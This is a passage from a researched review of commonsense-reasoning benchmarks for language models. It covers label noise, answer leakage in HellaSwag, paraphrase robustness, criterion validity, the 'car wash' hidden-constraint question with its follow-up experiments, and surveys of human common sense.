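The mismatched questions were harder for models than for people. GPT-4 chose the gold answer on 90% of the ordinary Social IQa questions and 54% of the mismatched ones, while the human majority's score fell from 94% to 71%. But this comparison used only about 26 mismatched questions per test, so the gap between 54% and 71% is four or five questions. All the raters lived in the United States, and people elsewhere might have disagreed with different gold answers.

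### How much labellers differ

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues collected new labels for *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (2024) to measure the disagreement that a single gold answer doesn't show. They took the method from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Noise* describes how judges give different sentences for the same case.

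The audit covered two tests, TG-CSR and ComVE. TG-CSR, from *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense*, has 2,379 prompts about four situations, such as a camping trip and a dental cleaning. Nearly every prompt has both a true-or-false and a multiple-choice form. Six annotators labelled them all: three PhD students and three researchers who worked on the study. ComVE consists of short sentences such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", and 244 crowd workers judged whether 2,000 of these were plausible, with five workers per sentence.

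Some people say "true" more readily than others. Kejriwal and colleagues call this level noise and measure it as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels, where "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0. It was small in the true-or-false form of TG-CSR, between 0.02 and 0.05, and reached 0.16 in one of the multiple-choice sets. Pattern noise arises because people differ over particular prompts. The audit breaks down the total variation as follows:

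$$SN^2 = LN^2 + PN^2 + \text{residual}$$

Here $SN$ is the standard deviation of all the labels, $LN$ is the level noise and $PN$ is the standard deviation of the prompts' average labels. $PN$ is a poor measure of disagreement, because it is large whenever a test mixes true and false statements. With 60 true statements and 40 false ones, it is 0.49 even if everyone agrees on every statement. Kejriwal and colleagues therefore added a modified version, the standard deviation of the prompts' standard deviations, which was 0.22 or 0.23 in all eight TG-CSR sets. But this version measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread across prompts, so it would be zero if people disagreed equally about every prompt.

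The same figures also give the chance that two annotators disagree, which is easier to interpret. Subtracting $PN^2$ from $SN^2$ leaves the average variance within a prompt, which is $0.476^2 - 0.401^2 \approx 0.066$ for the true-or-false prompts about a vacation abroad. The chance that two of the six annotators disagree is then $2 \times \tfrac{6}{5} \times 0.066$, or about 16%. Across the eight sets, it ranges from about 15% to 19%. For ComVE, all five workers agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497 and two dissented on 254, so two random workers disagree about 18% of the time. The crowd workers were thus about as consistent as the researchers and their students.

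Leaving out workers who had labelled only a few sentences reduced the level noise but hardly changed the pattern noise, so careless newcomers probably didn't cause most of the disagreement. Some of it may come from real differences of opinion, which this method can't separate from error.

Kejriwal and colleagues then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each of the three ComVE groups, using two sets of gold answers:

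| Workers' labels | Share of sentences | ChatGPT against the workers' majority | ChatGPT against the published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 62% | 95% | 95% |
| One dissents | 25% | 90% | 86% |
| Two dissent | 13% | 70% | 76% |

The choice of labels changed the scores on disputed sentences by 4 to 6 points, but in opposite directions. Weighted by group size, ChatGPT's overall score on ComVE is about 90% with either set of labels, so noisy labels barely affected it. They matter more for the remaining errors. By the workers' majority, about two-thirds of ChatGPT's errors would fall on the 38% of sentences that the workers disputed. A small lead of one strong model over another may therefore reflect little more than whose labels the test-maker used.

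### Answering without the question

Even a test with correct gold answers tells us little if a model can find them by elimination, as BERT often could on SWAG. In 2018, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues reported in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that BERT scored 70.0% when given only the endings and 80.9% when also given the opening caption. They concluded that SWAG may be poorly suited to measuring common sense, although they took the 11-point gain as a sign that BERT understood something of the situation.

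HellaSwag was designed to close this loophole. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check on HellaSwag with ten newer models, eight with 1 to 2 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. Removing the opening left 68% of the models' choices unchanged on average, and replacing it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave similar results. All ten models answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the opening.

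Chizhov and colleagues infer that the opening does not decide the model's answer in about 68% of cases. This inference is too strong, because a model may pick the right ending for its style when it can't see the opening and for its meaning when it can. Accuracy is a better measure. OLMo 2, one of the larger models, scored about 65% without the opening and 87% with it, while guessing gives 25%. It could therefore make about two-thirds of its gain over guessing (40 of 62 points) from the endings alone. For BERT on SWAG, the share was 80%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but HellaSwag seems to have reduced, though not eliminated, models' ability to find the right answer from the endings alone.

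The quality of the writing probably explains much of this, since a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the correct ones. Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. It marked at least one wrong ending as nonsense in 84.5% of the questions and the correct ending in 1.5%. It found grammatical errors in the wrong endings of 39.4% of the questions and in 6.1% of the correct endings. A model that picks the better-written ending will therefore often be right. Length can also hint at the answer. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

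Claude rated another ending as just as good as the gold one in 21.1% of the questions and found no plausible ending in 4.1%. These percentages depend on the judgment of one strict model, which rated only 4.9% of the questions as high quality. Claude also accepted 96.3% of the gold answers, but the researchers had told it which ones they were. Edwin Chen separately checked 300 questions in 2023 and found errors in 36% of them.

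Chizhov and colleagues then built GoldenSwag from the questions that survived several filters. They dropped any question with:

- a nonsensical or ungrammatical opening or gold ending, or a grammatical error in a wrong ending;
- a gold answer that Claude rejected, a second ending as good as the gold one, or no plausible ending;
- content that Claude refused to assess on ethical grounds;
- endings of very different lengths, or somewhat different lengths if the gold ending was the longest;
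- a gold ending that at least seven of the ten models had found without the opening.

That left 1,525 questions, 15.2% of the original set. On GoldenSwag, the two larger models scored higher than before the filtering, and the small ones scored lower. The small models scored below 25% when they weren't shown the opening, but the last filter largely guaranteed this by removing the questions that these same models had answered correctly without it. A fairer check would test models that weren't used for the filtering.

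### Rewording the questions

Someone who understands a commonsense problem can still solve it when it is phrased differently. To test whether language models can too, Trichelair and colleagues swapped the two names or objects in the 131 of 273 Winograd schemas that still made sense afterwards. For example, "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie" became "Janie did not pass the ball to Emma", which also switched the right answer. On these schemas, the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model they tested fell from 67.9% to 61.8% after the swap, and that of a combination of 14 language models fell from 63.4% to 53.4%, close to guessing.

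For *WinoWhat* (2025), Gevers, De Marez and colleagues rewrote the 1,267 sentences in WinoGrande's public validation set so that the blank comes last. They used language models to generate the new sentences, picked the best, corrected 433 by hand and removed 82 questions whose originals were faulty. All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the rewritten sentences. The best, Llama 2 70B, fell from 78% to 70%.

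Memorization explains little of the drop. The training data of Pythia, a set of open models, contains none of the original sentences, yet the largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%. The training data of the first Llama models contains 22 of the sentences, but they did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the rest.

The scoring is a more likely cause, because moving the blank changes it. For the original sentences, a common method fills in each option and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words after it. For "because the _ is too big", it compares the probability of "is too big" after "trophy" with its probability after "suitcase". When the blank is at the end, nothing comes after it, so the method compares the probabilities of "trophy" and "suitcase" themselves, which also depend on how common and how long each word is. Gevers and colleagues think the new method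 captures the reasoning better and that this could explain the drop. The new method could equally have added a source of error. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the wording and the scoring changed together.

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes each of 1,600 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in seven ways, producing 11,200 variants. One kind of variant simply rewords the question. Three others ask for the cause of an event, ask the model to put shuffled sentences in order, or give the ending and ask what came before. The remaining three change the story so that a formerly wrong ending becomes right, remove a needed detail so that no ending fits, or add "not".

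People scored 96% on the original questions and 97% on the variants. GPT-4o, the most robust of the 41 models, fell from 90% to 76%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 90% to 73%. But plain rewording lowered the models' scores only slightly. If that also holds for WinoGrande, the change in scoring probably accounts for much of the drop on WinoWhat.

Adding "not" reduced accuracy the most. Models averaged 9% on these variants, well below the 25% they would get by guessing, so they mostly chose things that would happen without the "not". The low scores may partly reflect flaws in the questions. In the printed example, a woman grasps a barbell and the model has to complete "The lady will not". The gold answer, "swings and lands in her arms", is ungrammatical after "not", while two of the wrong options are grammatical. Li and colleagues also scored the open models by the probability they gave each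 ending. Writers seldom deny something that nobody expected, so a low probability for the gold answer may accurately predict what people write.

The wording of the prompts also affected scores. When the researchers showed the open models three solved examples and had them reason in English before answering, the models' average on the variants rose from 45% to 65%. A good part of the gap between models and people therefore came from the test procedure rather than missing knowledge.

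### Whether scores predict performance elsewhere

A faulty test can still be useful if its scores predict how models do on other tasks, a property called criterion validity, and a cleaned-up test may predict no better than the original. Gevers and Daelemans tested criterion validity directly in a study published in August 2026. They ran 23 open models from six families on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA, and on a revised version of each: WinoWhat, GoldenSwag, a filtered Social IQa and a paraphrased PIQA.

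They compared the results with eight outside tasks that also depend on unstated everyday knowledge. In a false-belief question, for example, someone moves Nadia's ice cream while she is out, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The table lists each task and its number of questions. The last two columns show how well commonsense scores predicted the results of unfamiliar models.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, macro-F1 |
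|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | what a person wrongly believes | 192 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | whether a series of physical events makes sense | about 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | what a sentence takes for granted | 201 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| TimeDial | a time or duration missing from a dialogue | 60 | above 0 | not used |
| Implicature | what a sentence suggests without stating it | 121 | not above 0 | above 0 |
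| Indirect Requests | whether a remark is really a request | 64 | not above 0 | above 0 |
| SARC7 | the kind of sarcasm in a remark | about 100 | below 0 | below 0 |
| CEI | what a speaker feels or means | 31 | below 0 | below 0 |

Macro-F1 is an alternative to accuracy that weights every answer category equally, so a model gains little by always choosing the most common one.

Most revisions left the order of the models nearly unchanged. Gevers and Daelemans measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average correlation between tests was about 0.92 for the four originals and about 0.75 for the revised versions. The drop was mainly because WinoWhat ranked the models differently. WinoWhat also predicted results on False Beliefs less well than the original WinoGrande did, with a correlation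 of 0.35 compared with 0.88. For the other three pairs of original and revised tests, Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable evidence that revision improved prediction.

GoldenSwag drops 85% of HellaSwag's questions but ranks models in much the same order. The faults that Chizhov and colleagues found in HellaSwag are real, but they seem to affect most models in similar ways. The original is therefore nearly as useful for someone who only wants to rank models like those tested.

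Before adjusting for general ability, the commonsense tests correlated clearly with False Beliefs and TRIP, and with SARC7 when it was scored by accuracy. Some of the significant correlations with Implicature were negative, so models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse on it. But a positive correlation may arise only because more capable models do better at many things. To separate common sense from general ability, Gevers and Daelemans used three control tests: BLiMP, which tests grammar; three subjects from MMLU-Redux (abstract algebra, formal logic and college mathematics); and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

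They first used the controls in partial correlations. They converted the scores to ranks and predicted each model's rank from its size, family and control scores. They then checked whether models that ranked higher than predicted on a commonsense test also did so on the outside task. Testing many pairs makes some correlations look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. None of the partial correlations was significant after the correction, although the one between HellaSwag and TRIP remained large.

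The tests may still measure something besides general ability, because the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With 23 models and at least seven variables to adjust for (size, control performance and five to mark the model families), a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to reach statistical significance, even before the correction.

Their other method tests whether commonsense scores help predict how models from an untested family will score. They fitted a regression to five of the six families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. One version of the regression used only model size and the control scores, and the others added the commonsense scores. They measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score for every model, and negative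 for predictions worse than that.

Adding commonsense scores raised $R^2$ for accuracy from −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. The benefit was smaller on Presupposition, and results on the remaining tasks were mixed or negative. These are the best results among versions that used the original tests, the revised tests or both, so they look slightly better than results from a single version chosen in advance. Because there are only six families, Gevers and Daelemans present the results as descriptive.

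Even the two clear successes have more than one possible explanation. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP may be easier to predict because, as in the commonsense tests, the model picks the option that fits a stated situation. The controls may also be too hard to measure general ability in small models. Small models probably score near chance on graduate-level science, so HellaSwag might improve the prediction simply because it measures their general ability better.

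Overall, the tests correlated less strongly with matching tasks than with mismatched ones. If they measured separate kinds of common sense, Social IQa should predict the social tasks best, and PIQA and HellaSwag the physical ones. Physical and event reasoning came closest to this pattern, but not consistently. This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that a test's name only weakly indicates what it measures.

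The tests were little help in choosing a model. A model's accuracy rank on a commonsense test differed from its rank on an outside task by about six places on average, compared with 7.7 if the 23 models were ranked at random. The top three models on a commonsense test and the top three on an outside task typically had about one model in common.

Part of this mismatch may arise because several of the outside tasks are too short to rank models well. CEI has only 31 questions, so a model's score has a margin of error of up to 18 points either way, and even a perfect measure of common sense would predict it poorly. The study also covers only open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from families released by 2024. The strongest systems of 2026 score close together near the top of the old tests, where small differences probably predict even less. Gevers and Daelemans scored everything by the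 probability of fixed options, which makes the results comparable but doesn't test how models behave when they write their own answers. A link between PIQA and TRIP therefore doesn't show that models with higher PIQA scores are better at open-ended tasks such as planning a dinner.

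## Controlled experiments with unstated everyday facts

In February 2026, many leading models failed a short commonsense question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away.

They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. This requirement is a hidden constraint, which is an unstated everyday fact that decides the right answer. The question does state the distance, which favors walking, as it would for almost any other errand.

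### The car wash question

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a user named Kévin on the social network Mastodon. He asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. Within days, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reported a larger trial. It was published on the website of Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

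On the first try, 11 of the 53 models chose driving, the right answer. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five chose driving every time, 15 chose it sometimes and 33 never did. Across these 530 runs, the models chose driving 20% of the time. The usual reason given for walking was that it saves fuel over such a short distance.

Some of the right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving, but it argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that driving 50 meters therefore pollutes less. In the ten later runs it made the same argument and chose walking every time. Success also did not follow general ability. The small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times.

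Many readers objected that people would fail the question too. Rapidata, a company that collects quick judgments online, put it to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better, and GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, did about as well.

Repeating the car wash question has become less informative as it has spread, because a model may now answer correctly by drawing on descriptions of it. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of 50 models that was online by June 2026, 36 of the 49 votes were still for walking. But in another session on Opper's site, Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered correctly and cited descriptions of the car wash test, including the mistake other models make.

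### Varying the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, turned the anecdote into an experiment. In work that they first published in March 2026, they took seven open models, whose exact probabilities researchers can read, and changed the distance while keeping the rest of the question fixed. They added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

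$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk} \mid d) - \log P(\text{drive} \mid d)$$

A positive score at distance $d$ means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At a score of 2.3, "walk" is about ten times as probable.

With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, meaning walking was from about nine to about a million times as probable as driving. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favored driving.

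To find out what the hidden constraint contributed, Li and colleagues needed a similar question without one. They used a trip to a coffee shop, for which walking makes sense when the shop is near and driving when it is far. They then asked both questions at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. If the constraint controlled the decision, the car wash curve would stay below zero at every distance and be roughly flat. If the constraint were only one consideration among others, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower by some amount $\delta$:

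$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta, \qquad \delta < 0$$

The second pattern appeared in all seven models. The table gives four of them.

| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee | Score at 10 m, car wash | First distance that favors driving, coffee | First distance that favors driving, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
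| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need to bring the car lowers every score, so it does affect these models, but in six of them the effect is too weak to outweigh a short distance. Qwen3-32B would recommend walking to a car wash a kilometer away.

Li and colleagues also report that the two curves correlate at 0.80 or more in every model. The correlation is weak evidence on its own, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The distances at which the models switch to driving are better evidence.

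GPT-OSS-120B's results are harder to interpret. Its car wash curve is below zero at every distance, as it should be, and Li and colleagues' only reason for denying that the constraint controls the decision is that the curve keeps falling. A sensible person might also be more certain about driving when the car wash is 20 kilometers away. But the model barely favors walking even for coffee 10 meters away, so a small shift is enough to make it favor driving. In Wunderlich's trial, where the model wrote out a reason, it chose driving only once in ten runs. Its next-word probabilities evidently don't predict its written answers well.

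The experiment gave similar curves for filling the tank at a gas station and for replacing a flat tire at a tire shop. The tire example is a poor one, though, because Li and colleagues count driving as the correct answer. Driving on a flat can ruin the wheel, and they use it elsewhere as an example of something a driver can't sensibly do.

Distance also seems unusually likely to mislead models. When the misleading cue was instead a low price at a shop that didn't offer the needed service, five of six models chose correctly at every price.

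### From one question to hundreds

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a test from March 2026, has 100 questions in 20 categories, and each category covers one kind of mistake. One category repeats the car wash problem with other objects, such as a rental car that someone has to return across the street. Others cover broken devices, false premises, sarcasm and double negatives. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o and its smaller version scored lowest, at 39.7%. Extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before answering, added only about 3 points.

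Models averaged 40% on both the car wash category and questions about what somebody can see from a given spot. They averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, many of which resemble well-known puzzles. Scores for single categories are rough because each category has only five questions. Tang reports ten runs, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three, so a 20-point change in a model's score for a category is a difference of three answers.

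Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but didn't test any people. All eight models got three of the questions wrong in every run, and without human answers we can't tell whether the problem is with the models or the questions. In one question the internet connection is down, and the answer marked correct is to phone the provider instead of searching online for help, but someone with mobile data could reasonably do either.

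Li and colleagues built a larger set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). It combines four kinds of tempting fact (such as nearness or a low price) with five kinds of hidden constraint. Fourteen models tested in the spring of 2026 averaged 84.2% on the 142 basic questions with a constraint. They averaged 61.5% on questions where an object has to be present, like the car at the car wash, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of constraint. When the tempting fact in the same scenario was strong, medium or weak, accuracy was 70%, 76% and 84% respectively, which fits the result for distance.

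### Removing the constraint

A model can pass all these tests by always choosing the more cautious option. If it has learned that driving is the safe answer, it gets the car wash question right without considering that the car has to be there. A tester can expose this by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which makes walking the right answer.

HOB includes such altered questions, but most of them change too much else. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a few words at most. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. Five trained raters judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the answer. Li and colleagues then measured how much a model's choice depends on the constraint:

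$$S = p_{\text{present}} - p_{\text{absent}}$$

Here $p_{\text{present}}$ is how often the model makes the choice the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and $p_{\text{absent}}$ is how often it makes the same choice when the constraint doesn't apply. A perfect model has $S = 1$. A model that always chooses driving has $S = 0$, although it scores 100% on the usual kind of test. The average accuracy over the two versions is $(1 + S)/2$.

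The scores below are from July 2026, for six of the ten models tested.

| | Constraint present | Constraint absent | $S$ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 70.5% |
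| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | 93.3% |

All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one, so a test that leaves out the version without the constraint overstates how well each of them does. Leaving it out also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it ranks fourth when both versions count.

The human figures flatter people somewhat, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to pick the scenarios. Even so, the best model was about level with the raters. The kinds of constraint differed mainly in how often models missed them:

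| Kind of constraint | Example | Right when present | Applied when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | the car must be at the car wash | 73% | 19% |
| Capability | nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 92% | 21% |
| Validity | a car with a flat tire is unfit to drive | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | the gas station doesn't repair tires | 99.6% | 21% |
| Procedure | the store is closed | 99.7% | 28% |

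Li and colleagues' conclusion that leading models have not solved the car wash problem is true of only some of them. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average. On presence, GPT-5.4 was right in only 47% of its answers, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right in 96% of their answers. Some of that success may come from training text about the car wash question, although the other version of each scenario limits how much a memorized "drive" can help.

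### Constraints that models know but don't use

When a model tells someone to walk to the car wash, it may lack the fact that the car has to be there, or it may fail to apply that fact. Jo's experiment suggests a failure to apply it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 trials when asked the question alone. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. The follow-up question gives a strong hint, but a model that lacked this fact couldn't have used it.

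*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) studied the same failure with 1,145 requests in Chinese, each for something impossible. In one, the user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. The request includes many weights, prices and walking speeds. A correct response points out that the sand will run out of the funnel and does no calculation.

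Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of the requests, and GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%. The other ten models ranged from 8.8% to 44.5%. The top two are the newest models in any of the experiments here, but both came out in April 2026, so the scores don't cover the stronger models released since then. The scores also don't show how often models fail in daily use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that at least one strong model had failed and rewrote the rest. Both top models were among those used for this selection.

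Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. They also often noticed an impossible step and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, pointed out the impossible step early but still produced the plan for 44% of the requests, and noticed it and stopped for 27%. Wu and colleagues took cases where four models had noticed the problem and carried on, and asked about the impossible step without the surrounding story. The models then answered correctly 90% to 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues infer that the story suppresses knowledge that models have. That inference is well supported for these cases but unsurprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem the first time. The retest left out responses that never mentioned the problem, where missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation.

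In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (August 2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman recorded the numbers that two open models compute internally as they read a question. They then trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell from these numbers whether the question had a hidden constraint. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Yet the strength of this internal signal was only weakly related to the answer the model favored, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.22.

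A probe can succeed without detecting any constraint, because the two versions of a question differ in their words and the probe might only be separating "wash my car" from "buy a gift card". This is a concern here because the scenarios came from HOB. Li and colleagues later checked 100 HOB pairs, and only 4 differed as little as the pairs in CORE-100.

The paper's other experiment is more convincing because it changes the model's computation. The researchers first gave the model a version of the question that states the constraint and saved its internal numbers at one layer, or stage of processing. Then they ran the ordinary question and replaced the numbers at that layer with the saved ones. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the odds of the right answer nearly 600-fold and had little effect on questions without a constraint. Information at that layer can therefore change the decision, but ordinary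 questions don't supply it strongly enough. The same replacement had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, which may ignore the constraint or handle it at other layers.

The same paper found both kinds of error across 14 models in May 2026. Seven were at least 10 points more accurate when a constraint applied than when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 89% with a constraint and 60% without. The two GPT-OSS models made the opposite error, and the larger scored 69% with a constraint and 87% without.

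### What prompting changes

If models have the relevant fact, better instructions might get them to use it. In Jo's February 2026 trials, telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it was an expert adviser left its score at 0 out of 20. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to 6. Replacing those facts with an instruction to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised it to 17. The task the model wrote down was about moving the car in all 17 right answers and about moving the person in the three wrong ones.

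This gain did not carry over to a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) repeated the test in March on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the same four steps were placed inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching app, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In one case, it recommended walking, then correctly worked out in the steps that the car had to be there. Jo did not test the model without the four steps, so some of the perfect score may be due to the newer model.

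Wu and colleagues got large gains by adding a single instruction to check first whether the task is possible. GLM-5.1's score rose from 26% to 57%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every request in their test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%, and the test can't measure whether the instruction also makes models object to possible requests.

Li, Krishnan and Padman tested four prompts on ten models, including "think step by step" and an instruction to list what the goal requires. On average, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points where a constraint applied and fell by more than 40 points where none did. The prompts led models to mention the constraint almost every time, whether or not it mattered.

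Most of that loss disappeared in the July 2026 experiment with CORE-100. Models chose between two labeled options and a program read their choice, whereas in May a single AI judge had graded free-form answers. Three of the same prompts, tested on four models, changed $S$ by at most 0.06 in either direction. The only reliable gain among the 12 model-prompt combinations was 0.04, for DeepSeek R1 when told to break the goal into steps.

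The grading probably explains much of the difference. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 the hidden constraint and had it grade answers from CORE-100, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the constraint no longer applied. It made no such mistakes when given only the question, the correct answer and the response. The scenarios and the answer format also changed between May and July, so they may explain part of the difference. One prompt did cause harm in July. It told models to imagine that the most prominent object or place was missing, and DeepSeek R1 then applied absent constraints 31 points more often without getting better at spotting real ones.

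### A lack of common sense or a trick question

One defense of the models is that the car wash question leaves too much out. It doesn't say where the car is, and someone might walk over to check the queue or to meet a friend who has the car. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay from early 2026, replies with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that in ordinary conversation, listeners assume a speaker has mentioned whatever matters, so the person would have said if the car were somewhere unusual.

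Of the 10,000 people asked, 71.5% chose driving, far fewer than would be expected if the answer were as obvious as critics of the models claim. Careless clicking can't easily explain the other answers. If everyone who understood the question chose driving and the others picked at random, 57% of people would have had to be guessing. Many people probably made the same mistake as the models and thought only of the distance. They chose between two buttons and gave no reasons, so some may also have pictured a situation in which walking makes sense.

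More careful raters seem to have had trouble with the car wash scenario too. Of the 141 candidate scenarios for CORE-100, 41 were left out of the final set, and the list of failures includes HOB's number for the car wash. The only recorded reason is that it failed validation after one rewrite, which could mean that raters disagreed or that the wording sounded unnatural.

But this defense doesn't fit the models' explanations, most of which discussed fuel and exercise rather than any ambiguity in the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation mentioned that driving would make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but its answer was still to walk. People's score of 71.5% is still far above the models' 20% in February.

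The CORE-100 scenarios are stronger evidence than the original question because the raters agreed on the answers, so ambiguity can explain few of the errors. On those scenarios, the ten models of July 2026 missed 27% of the constraints that require an object to be present, but under 1% of those about validity, scope or procedure. This looks more like a specific weakness in some models than a general lack of common sense: they give a short distance more weight than a fact they can state when asked.

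## Surveys of which beliefs people share as common sense

In the car wash poll, 28.5% of people chose the answer that researchers count as wrong. People may disagree just as much about other things that seem obvious to test writers. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) measured such disagreement by asking 2,046 people about 4,407 claims. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) tested 35 models on the same claims.

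### What people agreed on

Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, of the University of Pennsylvania, took their claims from seven sources. Some, such as "A ball is round", came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, the databases behind several commonsense tests. Online participants wrote others when prompted with a topic or the start of a sentence. The remaining 38% came from news stories, American campaign emails and aphorisms, where people invoke common sense to persuade others.

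In September 2022, Whiting and Watts recruited raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person rated 50 random claims, which gave each claim about 23 ratings. For every claim, the person answered two questions:

- Do you agree with this statement?
- Do you think most other people would agree with this statement?

The second question matters because people rely on knowing what others know. When Nadia asks her flatmate to put the shopping away, she assumes he knows that ice cream belongs in the freezer, and he assumes she will look for it there.

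Whiting and Watts turned the answers into two measures for each claim. Consensus describes how one-sided the raters' own views are. If $p$ is the share who agree, then

$$c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

Consensus, $c$, is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Awareness, $a$, is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority takes. The claim's commonsensicality is $\sqrt{c \times a}$. For example, 19 of 22 raters agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 expected most others to agree, which gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a commonsensicality of 0.83. The median claim scored 0.70.

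Plainly worded facts about the physical world, such as the claim that triangles have three sides, scored highest. On a 100-point scale, claims that raters classed as facts averaged about 9 points higher than those they classed as opinions. Claims about technology and natural science scored high, while those about philosophy and religion scored low. Claims that participants wrote themselves scored higher than those from news stories, campaigns and aphorisms, so people seem to appeal to common sense most often for the kinds of claims that are least widely shared.

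A person's age, income, education and politics had little effect on how closely they matched the majority. People who were good at reading others' emotions matched it more closely, according to the university's account of the study (Magubane, 2024). Groups with similar scores may still hold different beliefs. Only about 8 of each person's 50 claims came from campaign emails, so disagreeing with the majority on two more of them would lower a person's agreement by just 4 points.

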